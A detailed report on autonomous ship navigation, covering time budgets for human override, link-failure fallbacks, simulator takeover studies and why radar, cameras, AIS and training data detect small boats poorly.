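alert time + understanding time + decision time + link time + manoeuvre time ≤ time budget

Link time here includes the time the software needs to release control. In the example, the time budget ends when the ship would reach the boat if it kept its present course, and the avoiding turn takes 120 seconds.

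| Detection distance | Time budget | Avoiding turn | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 480 s | 120 s | 360 s |
| 1 nautical mile | 240 s | 120 s | 120 s |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 120 s | 120 s | 0 s |

The person's time to act shrinks faster than the detection distance because the turn always takes the same amount of time. Halving the distance from two miles to one removes two-thirds of the person's time. Halving it again removes the rest, so at half a mile neither a better display nor a faster operator can help. Anyone who counts the override as a safeguard therefore has to state the detection distance it depends on.

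The assumed 120 seconds agrees well with IMO's limit. At 7.7 metres per second, the ship would cover the 900 metres of advance in 117 seconds. A 90-degree turn actually takes longer, since the ship follows a curve and loses speed, but what matters is how much of the distance to the boat the turn uses up. The 120 seconds is that distance converted into time at the original speed.

The example is still a simplification, and its errors do not all go in the same direction:

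- The ship only just meets the standard. Many ships turn more tightly.
- Missing a small boat takes less than a 90-degree turn, so the ship could start somewhat later and scrape past. Passing at a comfortable distance would mean starting earlier.
- The limit applies to the middle of the ship, but the bow is 100 metres ahead of it when the turn begins, and the stern swings outwards during the turn.
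- IMO's test conditions are calm, deep and unrestricted water. Shallow water can make the turn much wider.
- The boat stays where it is. If it were heading towards the ship at 5 knots, the two-mile budget would be 360 seconds instead of 480.

The same subtraction gives the maximum delay a data link can have. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship's Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* takes a geometric approach, using the ship's turning circle to estimate the delay at which a remote manoeuvre ends in a collision. Simulator experiments provided the turning circle, and the method could identify where and when the collision would happen. In the drifting-boat example, the critical delay depends on the operator as well as the ship. With detection at one mile, the link can take up to 60 seconds if the operator needs 60 seconds, but only 5 seconds if the operator needs 115.

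### Response time and response deadline

Norwegian researchers have published a more general condition of this kind. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, compare two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. The operator may leave the controls only if

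T_DL > T_MR

and only if the automation can calculate the deadline and alert the operator in time. If it can keep control for a while but cannot calculate for how long, the operator has to stay close and judge how long an absence is safe.

The two conditions are compatible if T_DL ends early enough for the command to arrive and the ship to turn. For a boat detected two miles ahead, that makes T_DL just under 360 seconds. Rødseth and colleagues roughly estimate T_MR at one minute for crew who are awake but busy with something else, and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. For a remote operator, Rødseth and Wennersberg think less than a minute is very likely, based partly on experiments with car drivers. Actual response times may differ from these estimates.

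With a response time of one minute, the software has to detect the drifting boat at least 0.75 miles away, because the ship covers that distance in the 180 seconds needed for the response and the turn. If the crew is asleep, the software has to detect the boat at 5.5 miles. Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. Such a radar could plausibly detect a large steel ship early enough, but it is much less likely to detect a small motorboat in time.

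T_DL is a minimum, so the vessels that the software detects latest should determine it. Suppose the software usually detects cargo ships at six miles and small boats at one mile. The deadline for cargo ships would be long enough to let the crew go to bed, but the deadline for small boats would be under two minutes. Software that has not detected a boat can't include it in the calculation, and may report a long deadline when the true one has almost run out.

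Rødseth and Wennersberg also want software to hand over control before it reaches the edge of its Operational Design Domain (ODD), so that the operator has time to respond instead of having to take over instantly. They call this "constrained autonomy". For example, a camera system designed for visibility above two miles would have to call the operator while visibility was still dropping towards that limit.

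None of this is a binding rule yet. ISO's vocabulary defines neither time, although Rødseth and Wennersberg report that an informative annex links degrees of human control to degrees of automation. IMO's Code calls for "ample time" but gives no formula. The inequality would be a good way to make that phrase testable if developers had to show their deadline for small boats as well as ships.

### When the link fails

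Chapter 17 of IMO's Code deals with connectivity. The link between ship and ROC should have enough capacity, reliability and speed for safe operation, though the chapter sets no limit in milliseconds. Requirements should reflect the phase of the voyage. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. If capacity does drop, the most important data should get through first, so that video does not delay a rudder order. The system's operators should monitor the link and have measures ready for a disconnection, including entering a fallback state when necessary.

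Two modems on different mobile networks protect a ship if one provider's equipment fails, but not if a steel structure blocks both signals. In Emden, signals from both networks weakened near the same cranes and docks. Bokern and colleagues had not yet implemented message prioritisation in their test system, though the guidelines they used call for it.

Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be silent before the ship treats the link as lost. If the ship enters its fallback after two seconds, it may do so every time it passes a crane. If it waits 30 seconds at 15 knots, it travels 230 metres while no one can correct it.

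*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that if a remotely driven road vehicle loses its connection and has no onboard automation that can drive, no system is left that can continue safely. A supervised ship seems better off because its software can keep steering, but this may not help much during an override, when the operator has taken over because the software was getting something wrong.

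Suppose the link fails 20 seconds into the turn away from the motorboat. If the software returns to its route, it steers the ship back towards the boat. If it keeps the last rudder order, the ship turns in a circle. If it holds the present heading, the ship may not have turned far enough. The master could finish the turn from the bridge, but only after getting there and learning that control is available. On a ship with nobody aboard, the outcome depends on the response that engineers chose months earlier.

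An ROC failure can affect several ships at once. Rødseth and Wennersberg refer to a proposed control room where each operator handles up to six ships. If such a centre lost power, all its ships could enter a fallback state within moments of each other. Under the Code, neither an ROC's failure nor its recovery should put a ship in an unsafe state.

### When stopping is dangerous

The Code requires only that a fallback state not result in an intolerable risk, and ISO's vocabulary has the same condition. The fallback therefore doesn't have to be stopping, though that seems the obvious choice, as it does for a car with a failed sensor. Rødseth and Wennersberg write that a fallback is "in general not a minimum risk".

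The 200-metre ship might lose its link and stop in a busy traffic lane, with another ship following two miles behind at the same speed. If the first ship slows evenly over 3,000 metres, it takes about 13 minutes to stop, and the ship behind covers 6,000 metres in that time. The gap shrinks from 3,700 metres to 700, which is less than the 900 metres a similar ship may use for a 90-degree turn.

An attentive officer on the second ship would notice the first ship slowing down in time to steer around it. Software could be slower to react if it relies on the standard forecast, which assumes constant speeds. While both ships are doing 15 knots, that forecast shows them getting no closer, so the danger appears only as the first ship slows down.

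Stopping can also disrupt a manoeuvre that another ship has begun. In a crossing, the give-way vessel often turns to pass behind the stand-on vessel. If the stand-on vessel then loses its link and stops, it stays in the water the other ship is heading for.

A stopped ship also drifts with the wind and current, possibly into the opposite lane or onto a shoal. An anchor can hold it in place if the water is shallow enough, but the COLREGs require ships to avoid anchoring, as far as practicable, in a traffic separation scheme, the marine equivalent of a divided road.

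In a traffic lane, keeping the same course and speed can be safer for a few minutes, but it would be disastrous with a drifting boat ahead. This is why the IMO allows for several fallback states and, where the risk assessment calls for it, expects more than one independent option to be available at all times. The ship still has to pick the right one. Leaving the lane before stopping is often best, but it requires working sensors and a clear path. A ship whose radar has failed in fog may have to stop in the lane, because leaving it would mean crossing traffic that the software cannot detect.

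## How well people take over in practice

Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate that a remote operator responds in less than a minute is based partly on experiments with car drivers. Researchers have since tested people at the controls of a simulated autonomous vessel, and have asked experienced masters how long they take to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. In the simulator, everyone took control in time when they had a minute before the collision, but nobody did when they had 20 seconds, no warning and three vessels to watch.

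### A simulator experiment with an autonomous ferry

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed *milliAmpere2*, a small autonomous passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. NTNU researchers used a virtual copy of the ferry to study how people ashore take control of it. The results appear in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) and *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024). The papers share several authors, the same number of participants and apparently the same five experimental factors, so they are probably two analyses of one experiment, and their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

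Of the 32 participants, 16 were licensed navigators and 16 regularly played video games. They watched the virtual ferry cross the canal by itself at 3 knots. When a motorboat came within 40 metres, the ferry detected it and gradually stopped to let it pass, as its designers intended. Stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat, and the software could not deal with two boats at once. To avoid a collision, the participant had to notice the danger, press a button to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

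The researchers varied five things:

- the time before the collision, which was 20 or 60 seconds
- the workload, either one ferry with fewer than ten boats around or three ferries with fifteen boats
- whether the system warned the participant that it needed help
- how long the participant had been watching beforehand, which was 5 or 30 minutes
- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer

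Cheng and colleagues give the share of takeovers that came before the collision:

| | One ferry, light traffic | Three ferries, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, with or without a warning | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds, with a warning | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, no warning | 75% | 0% |

In the hardest combination, people needed more than 20 seconds but less than 60, which fits the estimate of less than a minute, at least for someone already sitting at the controls. Based on the table, a warning also appears to matter most when the operator is busy. It raised the success rate from 75 to 100 per cent with one ferry, and from 0 to 75 per cent with three.

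These percentages are rough because, with 32 people spread over eight combinations, each figure rests on only a handful of attempts. Even eight failures out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate of 30 per cent. In the workload comparison, participants with three ferries also had more traffic to watch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra ferries from that of extra boats.

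Navigators and gamers did about equally well. Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups had useful skills and neither excelled. This doesn't show that remote operators can do without seagoing experience. The task involved small boats, a joystick and a vessel that stops quickly, so it left out most of what a navigator learns about handling a large ship in traffic. A sample this small could also easily miss a moderate difference between the groups.

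### Taking over in time and taking over well

Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if the participant pressed the button even one second before the collision would have happened, so their 20 and 60 seconds do not include time for the manoeuvre itself. This matters little for an 8.4-metre ferry at 3 knots, but a 200-metre ship that needs two minutes to turn would hit the boat in both cases.

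They also rated a takeover as adequate if, when it happened, both boats were still farther away than the combined length of the ferry and the boat, about 15 metres. According to their statistical model, 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate when people had 60 seconds, and 20 per cent when they had 20 seconds. In the inadequate takeovers, the boat within 15 metres may sometimes have been the first one, for which the ferry had stopped.

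Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over. In three more, the participant took control but still collided. The danger continues after a takeover because the person still has to find a manoeuvre in the time that remains.

If all the conditions are equally likely, the model gives a 12 per cent probability of adequate steering after a takeover, 75 per cent of inadequate steering and 13 per cent of failure. To count as adequate, participants had to stay more than 15 metres from both boats and have a strategy they could describe afterwards. That is a demanding standard in a narrow canal, so much of the 75 per cent may have been untidy steering that put nobody at risk.

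### When the master is somewhere else on the ship

A master who is resting in a cabin has to get to the bridge before taking control. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used conventional ships to estimate how long this takes. They argue that an ordinary ship is autonomous from the master's point of view while a junior officer has the watch, because it sails without the master until the officer calls for help.

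In a survey, 47 master mariners said they would need an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimate was 10 minutes. The correlation between the masters' experience and their estimates was almost exactly zero.

These times are much longer than the roughly one minute that Rødseth and colleagues allow for crew who are awake but busy. In the drifting-boat example, the software has to detect the boat 1.2 nautical miles ahead if the master of the 200-metre ship needs 2.9 minutes, and 3 miles ahead if the master needs 10 minutes. A designer who uses the average will leave slower masters too little time.

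The masters also recalled the most stressful call of their careers. They estimated that they had 8.1 minutes on average to avert the danger and used 3.1 of them to get ready. These are averages, so some calls may have come much too late. Masters most often named collision avoidance as the reason for the call, though they must have dealt with such situations many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had waited too long before calling. Software that spends too long trying to solve a problem by itself would put the master in the same position.

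Masters also found the officer's explanation more useful than the ship's alarms. Of the 37 who answered, 27 called the officer's handover effective, 18 said the same of the automatic messages and alarms, and 11 found the alarms no help. On a ship where software rather than an officer alerts the master that help is needed, the master may have only the alarms and displays for information.

All these figures come from memory, and people are bad at recalling how long something took, especially under stress. The survey is better evidence that a takeover from elsewhere on the ship takes minutes than of exactly how many minutes it takes.

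### Losing track and trusting too much

The usual explanation for slow takeovers is a loss of situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who only watches has less reason to keep track of these things than someone who steers.

The ferry experiment gives this explanation little support. Cheng and colleagues chose watching times of 5 and 30 minutes because earlier psychological research suggested that people stay vigilant for about 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer wait affected boredom, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance. Among participants who gained control, those who had watched for 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats somewhat more often than those who had watched for 5. With so few people, the difference may well be due to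 chance.

Half an hour is too short to represent a watch at sea, which commonly lasts four hours. The participants were also told to keep watching the screens. People who volunteer for an experiment on autonomous ferries expect something to go wrong, unlike an operator on the fiftieth uneventful night of the year. The experiment shows that half an hour of monitoring does not necessarily ruin a takeover, but it does not show how months of routine would affect one.

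Overreliance is a different problem, because even an alert operator can wrongly assume that the software is handling the situation. This is an easy mistake to make in the ferry scenario. The ferry detects the first boat and stops, which looks competent, so the operator has little reason to suspect that stopping has created the next danger.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, point out that research on automated cars has identified excessive trust, mode confusion and mental overload as major barriers to safe operation. They find that few maritime studies have drawn on these findings. Evidence from cars is relevant to how people pay attention, but a driver can feel the car brake or swerve, while a remote operator has to get the same information from a screen.

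### Mode confusion and the grounding of HMNZS *Manawanui*

Mode confusion occurs when people are wrong about what the automation is doing. In October 2024 it contributed to the loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship that ran onto a reef off Samoa and later sank. The navy's court of inquiry found that the crew did not realise the autopilot was on. When the ship did not respond to their steering, they believed the thruster controls had failed.

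The mistake is easy to understand, because a ship that does not respond to the helm because the autopilot is steering behaves much like a ship with broken controls. Switching off the autopilot fixes only the first problem.

The autopilot was conventional automation, which follows its setting without learning from data or recognising other vessels. The accident therefore doesn't show how often AI navigation makes mistakes, and one case can't establish how common mode confusion is. It does show that a trained crew on the bridge of their own ship can fail to use a working override because they are mistaken about whether the autopilot is steering. Navigation software with more modes creates more opportunities for this mistake, though a good display could also make the active mode much clearer than it was on *Manawanui*. A remote operator also has to work out whether a ship that doesn't respond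 is on autopilot, has a mechanical fault or has lost its radio link.

### How many ships one person can supervise

Having one operator supervise several ships appeals to shipowners because it saves labour, and proposals go up to six ships per operator. Veitch and colleagues found that participants performed worse when they supervised three ferries instead of one. The main view showed one ferry at a time, so a participant with three had to switch between them, check each for danger, decide which needed help first and then take over.

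In that experiment, the operator still had only one emergency to solve. On real ships two emergencies can overlap, and the risk grows faster than the number of ships. Suppose each ship asks for help once every 10 hours on average and each request keeps the operator busy for 10 minutes. If there are n ships and the requests are independent, the expected number of overlaps per hour is roughly

n × (n − 1) × (1/10)² × (1/6)

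Each request takes 10 minutes. The first request can come from any of n ships, and an overlapping one from any of the other n − 1. With three ships, a request arrives while the operator is busy about once every 100 hours. With six ships, this happens once every 20 hours, or five times as often.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds as long as overlaps are fairly rare. Reality is probably worse, because requests are not independent. Fog or interference with satellite positioning can push several ships towards their limits at the same time. A ratio of one operator to six ships may work well on the open ocean, where requests are rare and deadlines are long, but be reckless near a port. This also gives an administration good reason to review an approval when a centre adds a ship.

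A second crew can take over some of the ships, as Norwegian operators plan, but the operator has to ask for help before the workload becomes unmanageable. The ferry experiment doesn't test this arrangement, because its participants worked alone. Its three ferries also shared traffic and weather in one canal, unlike three ships in different seas.

### Displays of reasons, alternatives and uncertainty

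If operators take over late because they don't understand what the software is doing, a more informative display should help. But operators have the least time to read an explanation during handovers and emergencies, when they most need one. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels and found that unsafe operator actions cluster in these situations.

They recommend that the software present its decision, the reasons for it and alternative actions. They suggest a chart of how close and how soon other vessels will pass, a trace of the COLREGs rule behind a manoeuvre, and a heat map of how robust the options are. For a crossing ship, the display might show that the software is turning to starboard because the other ship is on its starboard side, that slowing down would also work, and that a turn to port would leave very little margin if the estimate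 of the other ship's speed is slightly wrong. An operator who can see from the window that the other vessel is towing something would then know which part of the reasoning to doubt.

More information can also slow people down. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. The idea is sensible, but it adds another system that can be wrong. If the display misclassifies a confused operator as calm, it may withhold the explanation the operator needs. Faster takeovers are among the framework's stated aims, but the proposal is not proof that such displays achieve them.

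The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* addresses the narrower question of how well navigators understand the system. It describes displays with layers of information about a collision-avoidance system's reasoning, and reports effects on situational awareness in tests with 34 navigators in realistic traffic situations. Better awareness should make a good takeover more likely, but a navigator can understand a display and still finish reading it too late. In the ferry experiment, a plain warning that help was needed clearly affected whether people took over in time. Designers should probably get that warning right before they add anything more elaborate.

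### What seafarers think of an AI assistant

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of professional seafarers and nautical students about a "maritime assistant" that recommends manoeuvres. Sixty-six people completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. They looked at charts and traffic displays from two encounters, one clear and one ambiguous, and described what they would do. They then saw the assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The assistant was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had prepared.

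Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was suspicious or unreliable, but gave neutral answers to positive statements about trusting it. Their trust was almost the same in both encounters and did not differ significantly by age or time at sea. They found the output easy to understand, rating it 4.1 out of 5 on average.

The respondents also generally said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. The assistant was always right, and their own decisions mostly matched the correct ones, so there was seldom anything to change. Their answers therefore don't show that seafarers will avoid relying too much on software, because the study never tested whether they would follow bad advice.

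In the open answers, one respondent feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others expected junior officers to lose the ability to judge traffic, or pointed to faulty sensors and false satellite positions. But some thought the assistant would give young officers confidence and save time.

These answers are a useful list of what to test, because they come from people who know the work, but they do not show how often any of it happens. A person who sincerely promises to check every recommendation can stop checking after a hundred good ones, and someone who distrusts computers may still take over promptly when an alarm sounds.

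### Does a proven system need a human override?

People's mixed record raises the question of why a person should be allowed to override a system that engineers have proven safe. The same question comes up in maritime papers on meaningful human control. People sometimes override correct decisions. An officer who loses patience with a ship's planned turn and steers the other way may cause the collision that the software was about to avoid.

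The argument is stronger than it may first appear. Let q be the share of dangerous encounters in which the software chooses wrongly, and suppose that every uncorrected error ends in a collision. Let r be the share of these errors that the operator corrects in time, s the share of correct decisions that the operator overrides, and h the share of those needless overrides that end in a collision. An override then prevents more collisions than it causes only if

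q × r > (1 − q) × s × h

A human override that once reduced collisions can increase them as the software improves, even if the operator gets no worse. Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 dangerous encounters and the operator corrects 60 per cent of its errors. The operator also overrides 1 per cent of its correct decisions, and 5 per cent of those overrides end in a collision. In 100,000 encounters, the operator prevents 60 collisions and causes about 50. If better software is wrong only once in 10,000 encounters, the operator prevents 6 collisions and still causes about 50.

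The usual reply is that a proof of safety holds only within the conditions that engineers tested. The ferry's designers, for example, had a correct solution for one approaching boat, and the simulated ferry carried it out without malfunction. Engineers who tested only with single boats could have certified that behaviour as safe. The danger came from a second boat, and a person was the only protection available.

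The value of q also depends on which vessels the ship meets. Suppose the software is wrong once in 10,000 encounters overall but once in 50 when it meets small wooden boats. In 100,000 encounters with such boats, it makes 2,000 errors. An operator who corrects only 5 per cent of them prevents 100 collisions, about twice as many as the needless overrides cause. Removing the override based on the overall average would take protection away from the people on small wooden boats, who need it most.

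The existing data are not enough to determine how often operators spoil the software's good decisions. Every test in the ferry experiment contained a danger that the software could not handle, so taking over was always right. Three takeovers ended in collisions, but the ferry would have been hit anyway, so they do not count against the override. A fairer test would mix correct and faulty manoeuvres without telling operators which was which, and would count both needless and missed interventions.

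Until someone has good figures for both, I think the reply is the better guide on whether to keep the override, because nobody can test every combination of boats a ship will meet. But the sceptics are right that having an override doesn't guarantee protection. The people in the simulator could all take control with a minute's notice. An approval should not count the override as protection against hitting a boat that the software notices 20 seconds before impact, while the operator is watching two other vessels.

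## Why navigation AI performs worse for some vessels and conditions

When navigation software notices a vessel only 20 seconds before impact, that vessel is more likely to be a small fishing boat than a container ship. This is partly because small wooden and fibreglass boats return weak radar echoes and take up few pixels in a camera image. The other causes are human decisions that often disadvantage the same boats: which vessels must carry AIS, which images developers train on, and which error they train the software to minimise.

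### Weak radar echoes

A vessel's radar cross section measures how strongly it reflects radar. Engineers express it as the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The radar wave spreads out on its way to the vessel, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the power that reaches the antenna falls with the fourth power of the distance:

echo power ∝ cross section / distance⁴

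If a fishing boat has one-sixteenth of a tug's cross section, its echo is as strong as the tug's only at half the distance.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), small craft reflect little radar energy because smooth hulls give a poor echo, wood reflects less than metal, and fibreglass is transparent to radar. Radar often picks up the mast, boom and engine instead. These are too small to give a constant echo, and their echoes can strengthen or cancel each other. Tracking software that waits for several consistent echoes before reporting a vessel will therefore report such a boat late.

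Waves reflect radar too, and a radar cannot separate a boat's echo from that of the water right beside it. According to Liu and colleagues, longer-wavelength (S-band) sets resolve 10 to 30 metres in distance and 1 to 2.3 degrees in bearing. At two nautical miles, the boat's echo can therefore merge with the echo from a patch of sea about 150 metres wide and 30 metres long. Shorter-wavelength (X-band) sets detect small boats better because this patch is at most 65 by 15 metres, although rain and snow weaken their signal. A more powerful transmitter does not help much in rough water because it strengthens the echoes from the waves as well.

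Small boats can carry a radar reflector, but the SOLAS rule quoted in the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 349 (MF) Amendment 1* (2022) requires ships under 150 gross tonnage to have a reflector or similar device only "if practicable". The notice also cites the yacht *Ouzo*, lost with its crew in 2006, to show that poor radar visibility can be fatal.

A reflector's benefit is limited. Practical Boat Owner's *MAIB / Qinetiq results available to download* summarises laboratory tests by the defence technology company QinetiQ, which simulated a 16-knot wind and five-foot swells. Reflectors with a cross section of one square metre gave very poor visibility within 2.6 nautical miles. From two square metres upwards, a radar was significantly more likely to track the boat inside two miles. The ISO standard at the time required only 0.625 square metres. Yachting Monthly gives a later recommendation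 of at least 7.5 square metres for X-band radar. That is 12 times the ISO figure, but by the formula above it multiplies the detection range by only 1.9. An earlier version of the British notice, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 349*, warned skippers that even a boat with a reflector might not show up readily on ships' radars.

### Few pixels and little contrast

*ABOShips* (2021), a set of ship images from Finland, used a camera with a 65-degree field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide. In such an image, a six-metre boat seen side-on from one nautical mile is about 5 pixels wide, while a 200-metre ship is about 160. The boat reaches 32 pixels only at 280 metres, which a ship at 15 knots covers in 37 seconds.

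Developers often shrink images to save computing time, which leaves fewer pixels showing each vessel. Nanda, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *KOLOMVERSE*, collected Korean images 3,840 pixels wide, partly because high resolution helps software find small, distant objects. For some of their detectors, they then reduced the images to 416 by 416 pixels, so a boat that had been 40 pixels wide became about 4 pixels wide.

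Fog removes contrast. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the brightness g of a pixel in haze:

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

Here f is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the haze, and t the share of light that gets through. If t is 0.2, a hull keeps only a fifth of its original contrast with the haze. In uniform fog, t falls exponentially with distance, so a hull twice as far away keeps only 4 per cent. A large dark hull may still be recognisable at a fifth of its contrast because it covers thousands of pixels. A white fibreglass boat covers very few pixels and has little contrast with bright haze to begin with.

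Sun glare covers the water with bright spots, some no bigger than a distant boat. At night an ordinary camera records mainly lights, and a small boat may show only one. Small vessels can also disappear behind large ones. *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025) points out that because ships move slowly, a small vessel can stay hidden for a long time, and the software may lose track of it unless it stores the vessel's appearance for longer.

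### Boats without AIS

AIS could make up for a weak echo, since a radio broadcast does not depend on the hull's material. But SOLAS requires AIS only on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Most small fishing boats and yachts fall outside these limits. Some are covered by national rules, which differ by country, vessel size and activity.

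*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. It found that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa.

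These figures do not measure how many boats a nearby ship would fail to pick up on AIS. A vessel counts as untracked if it is missing from public AIS data, but some of these vessels broadcast in areas where satellites receive poorly or governments restrict the data, and a passing ship could still pick up their signal. The figures also leave out the smallest boats, because the satellites used to detect vessels found just over 70 per cent of those 25 metres long and hardly any under 15 metres. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) cites a UN estimate of 4.9 million fishing vessels worldwide in 2022, whereas Paolo and colleagues detected about 63,000 vessels of all kinds at any given moment.

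Most small boats with AIS use a simpler transponder, Class B, which transmits less often than the Class A transponders on large ships. In US coastal data from January 2024, *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) found Class B on 91 per cent of pleasure craft and 75 per cent of fishing vessels, while 99 per cent of cargo vessels had Class A. As a result, the recorded tracks of small boats are sparser and less accurate.

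### What the training pictures contain

Most public sets of labelled training images cover few places. KOLOMVERSE has more than two million images, but all come from Korean waters between November 2020 and February 2021. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents 100,576 images from the waters around Zhoushan in China, most of them from a camera on one supply vessel over three months. The ABOShips images come from a sightseeing boat that ran between 10:15 and 16:45, so the set has no night scenes. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) introduced a widely used Singapore set with 32 videos filmed from shore and only 4 from a moving vessel.

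For *LaRS*, Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) deliberately collected more varied scenes from lakes, rivers and seas, and labelled each with 19 attributes such as lighting and reflections. The dataset is small, however, with just over 4,000 labelled images.

Images of bad conditions are scarce even in datasets whose developers looked for them. Among the roughly 20,000 WUTDet images reserved for validation and testing, 3,380 show fog, 900 glare, 694 rain and 578 low light. Nanda and colleagues recorded in rain, snow and darkness, but excluded images in which glare or weak light made objects hard to identify. They have no recordings in winds of 14 metres per second or waves of 4 metres, both of which ocean-going ships meet, because their ships were not allowed to sail in those conditions.

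Liang and colleagues also counted how many marked objects in each set are small, meaning that they cover no more than 32 × 32 pixels:

| Image set | Images | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| SeaShips (public part) | 7,000 | 0.2% |
| MVDD13 | 35,474 | 0.5% |
| FVessel | 11,210 | 8.8% |
| Singapore set | 20,367 | 10.1% |
| WaterScenes | 54,120 | 26.3% |
| WUTDet | 100,576 | 34.8% |

SeaShips provides hardly any training examples of vessels at the distance where a ship should begin to react to them. A container ship far enough away covers as few pixels as a small boat, so the small objects in WUTDet could be mostly distant cargo ships, with few fishing boats among them.

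WUTDet labels every vessel simply as "ship", so nobody can use its labels to check whether a detector misses fishing boats more often than cargo ships. Liang and colleagues argue that vessel type is not critical for avoiding a collision and that people cannot reliably identify it in a very small object. The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker because the planner needs the type to apply the right COLREGs rule and developers need it to make that comparison. KOLOMVERSE also has a single class for ships, as does *VesselBench-800K* (2026), a collection of satellite images, which acknowledges that it does not measure imbalance between vessel types.

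Data-quality rules may not catch the omission. In *Data quality and management for the safety of MASS* (2024), the International Association of Classification Societies proposed that developers assess data for completeness, validity, accuracy, consistency, timeliness and similar properties. Coverage of vessel types is not on the list. "Completeness" could include it, but an image set with no kayaks can still have every field filled in correctly.

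### Why average error neglects rare boats

During training, the computer compares the detector's output with the human labels, calculates an error, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times over small batches of images. The quantity that falls is the average error over all examples, which is a weighted sum over groups:

average error = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + …

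where p is a group's share of the examples and e its error. A group with a share of 5 per cent has a weight of 0.05, however dangerous its errors are.

Suppose 95 per cent of the marked vessels are cargo ships and 5 per cent are fishing boats. The detector misses 2 per cent of the cargo ships and 20 per cent of the fishing boats, an average of 2.9 per cent. An adjustment then lowers the miss rate for cargo ships to 1 per cent but raises it for fishing boats to 35 per cent. The average falls to 2.7 per cent, so training favours the adjustment. (Real training uses a smoother measure than the miss rate, but the weighting is the same.)

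*Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) describes this effect in a general image dataset with 1,203 kinds of everyday object, where the imbalance biases detectors towards the frequent classes. KOLOMVERSE has a similar imbalance, with about 57 labelled ships for every buoy. Putting all vessels into one class does not remove the problem, because pictures of fishing boats remain just as rare.

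Rarity increases error most for vessels that are also unlike the rest, such as a rowing boat among tankers. If rare boats look much like common ones, the network can detect them from what it has learned about the common ones.

### Predicting paths and choosing manoeuvres

A detected boat can still cause trouble if the software misjudges where it is going. Path-prediction models are usually trained on AIS records, which leave out boats without AIS and contain poor data on boats with Class B AIS. Researchers can widen this gap when they clean the data. *Pairing AIS with RF* kept only cargo vessels because their tracks were better, although pleasure craft, yachts and fishing vessels made up the largest share of the tracks. That was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a path model trained on the same selection would have no examples of fishing boats.

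Data cleaning can also remove the manoeuvres that are hardest to predict. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) used tracks from the Rhine, split them wherever a vessel stopped or turned, and kept only upstream traffic. The resulting data suits river barges that hold their course. A trawler towing a net at 4 knots may turn 90 degrees to follow the fish, and six minutes later it is 0.57 nautical miles from its straight-line forecast position. A sailing boat tacking against the wind produces a similar error.

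Testing a model on traffic that differs from its training data can expose such a weakness. *Protocol before progress* (2026) divided a Danish sea area in two and kept the western part out of training. Fishing vessels account for 36.1 per cent of the data in the western part, compared with 13.4 per cent in the part used for training. Passenger traffic accounts for 5.5 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent. If researchers instead divide the tracks at random, training and testing contain the same mix of vessels, and a model that fails on fishing boats can still score well.

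Software that learns collision avoidance by trial and error depends in the same way on its simulator, which rewards it for passing safely. If every other vessel in the simulator is a merchant ship that holds its course and obeys the COLREGs, the software can learn to rely on that behaviour. For example, if passing close behind other vessels was always safe in training, it might do the same behind a trawler towing a net. This risk is inferred from how the method works rather than from measured failures. Developers can add trawlers and sailing boats to the simulator, but making them move realistically requires tracks of real ones, which AIS records poorly.

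### Benchmark results by size, light and class

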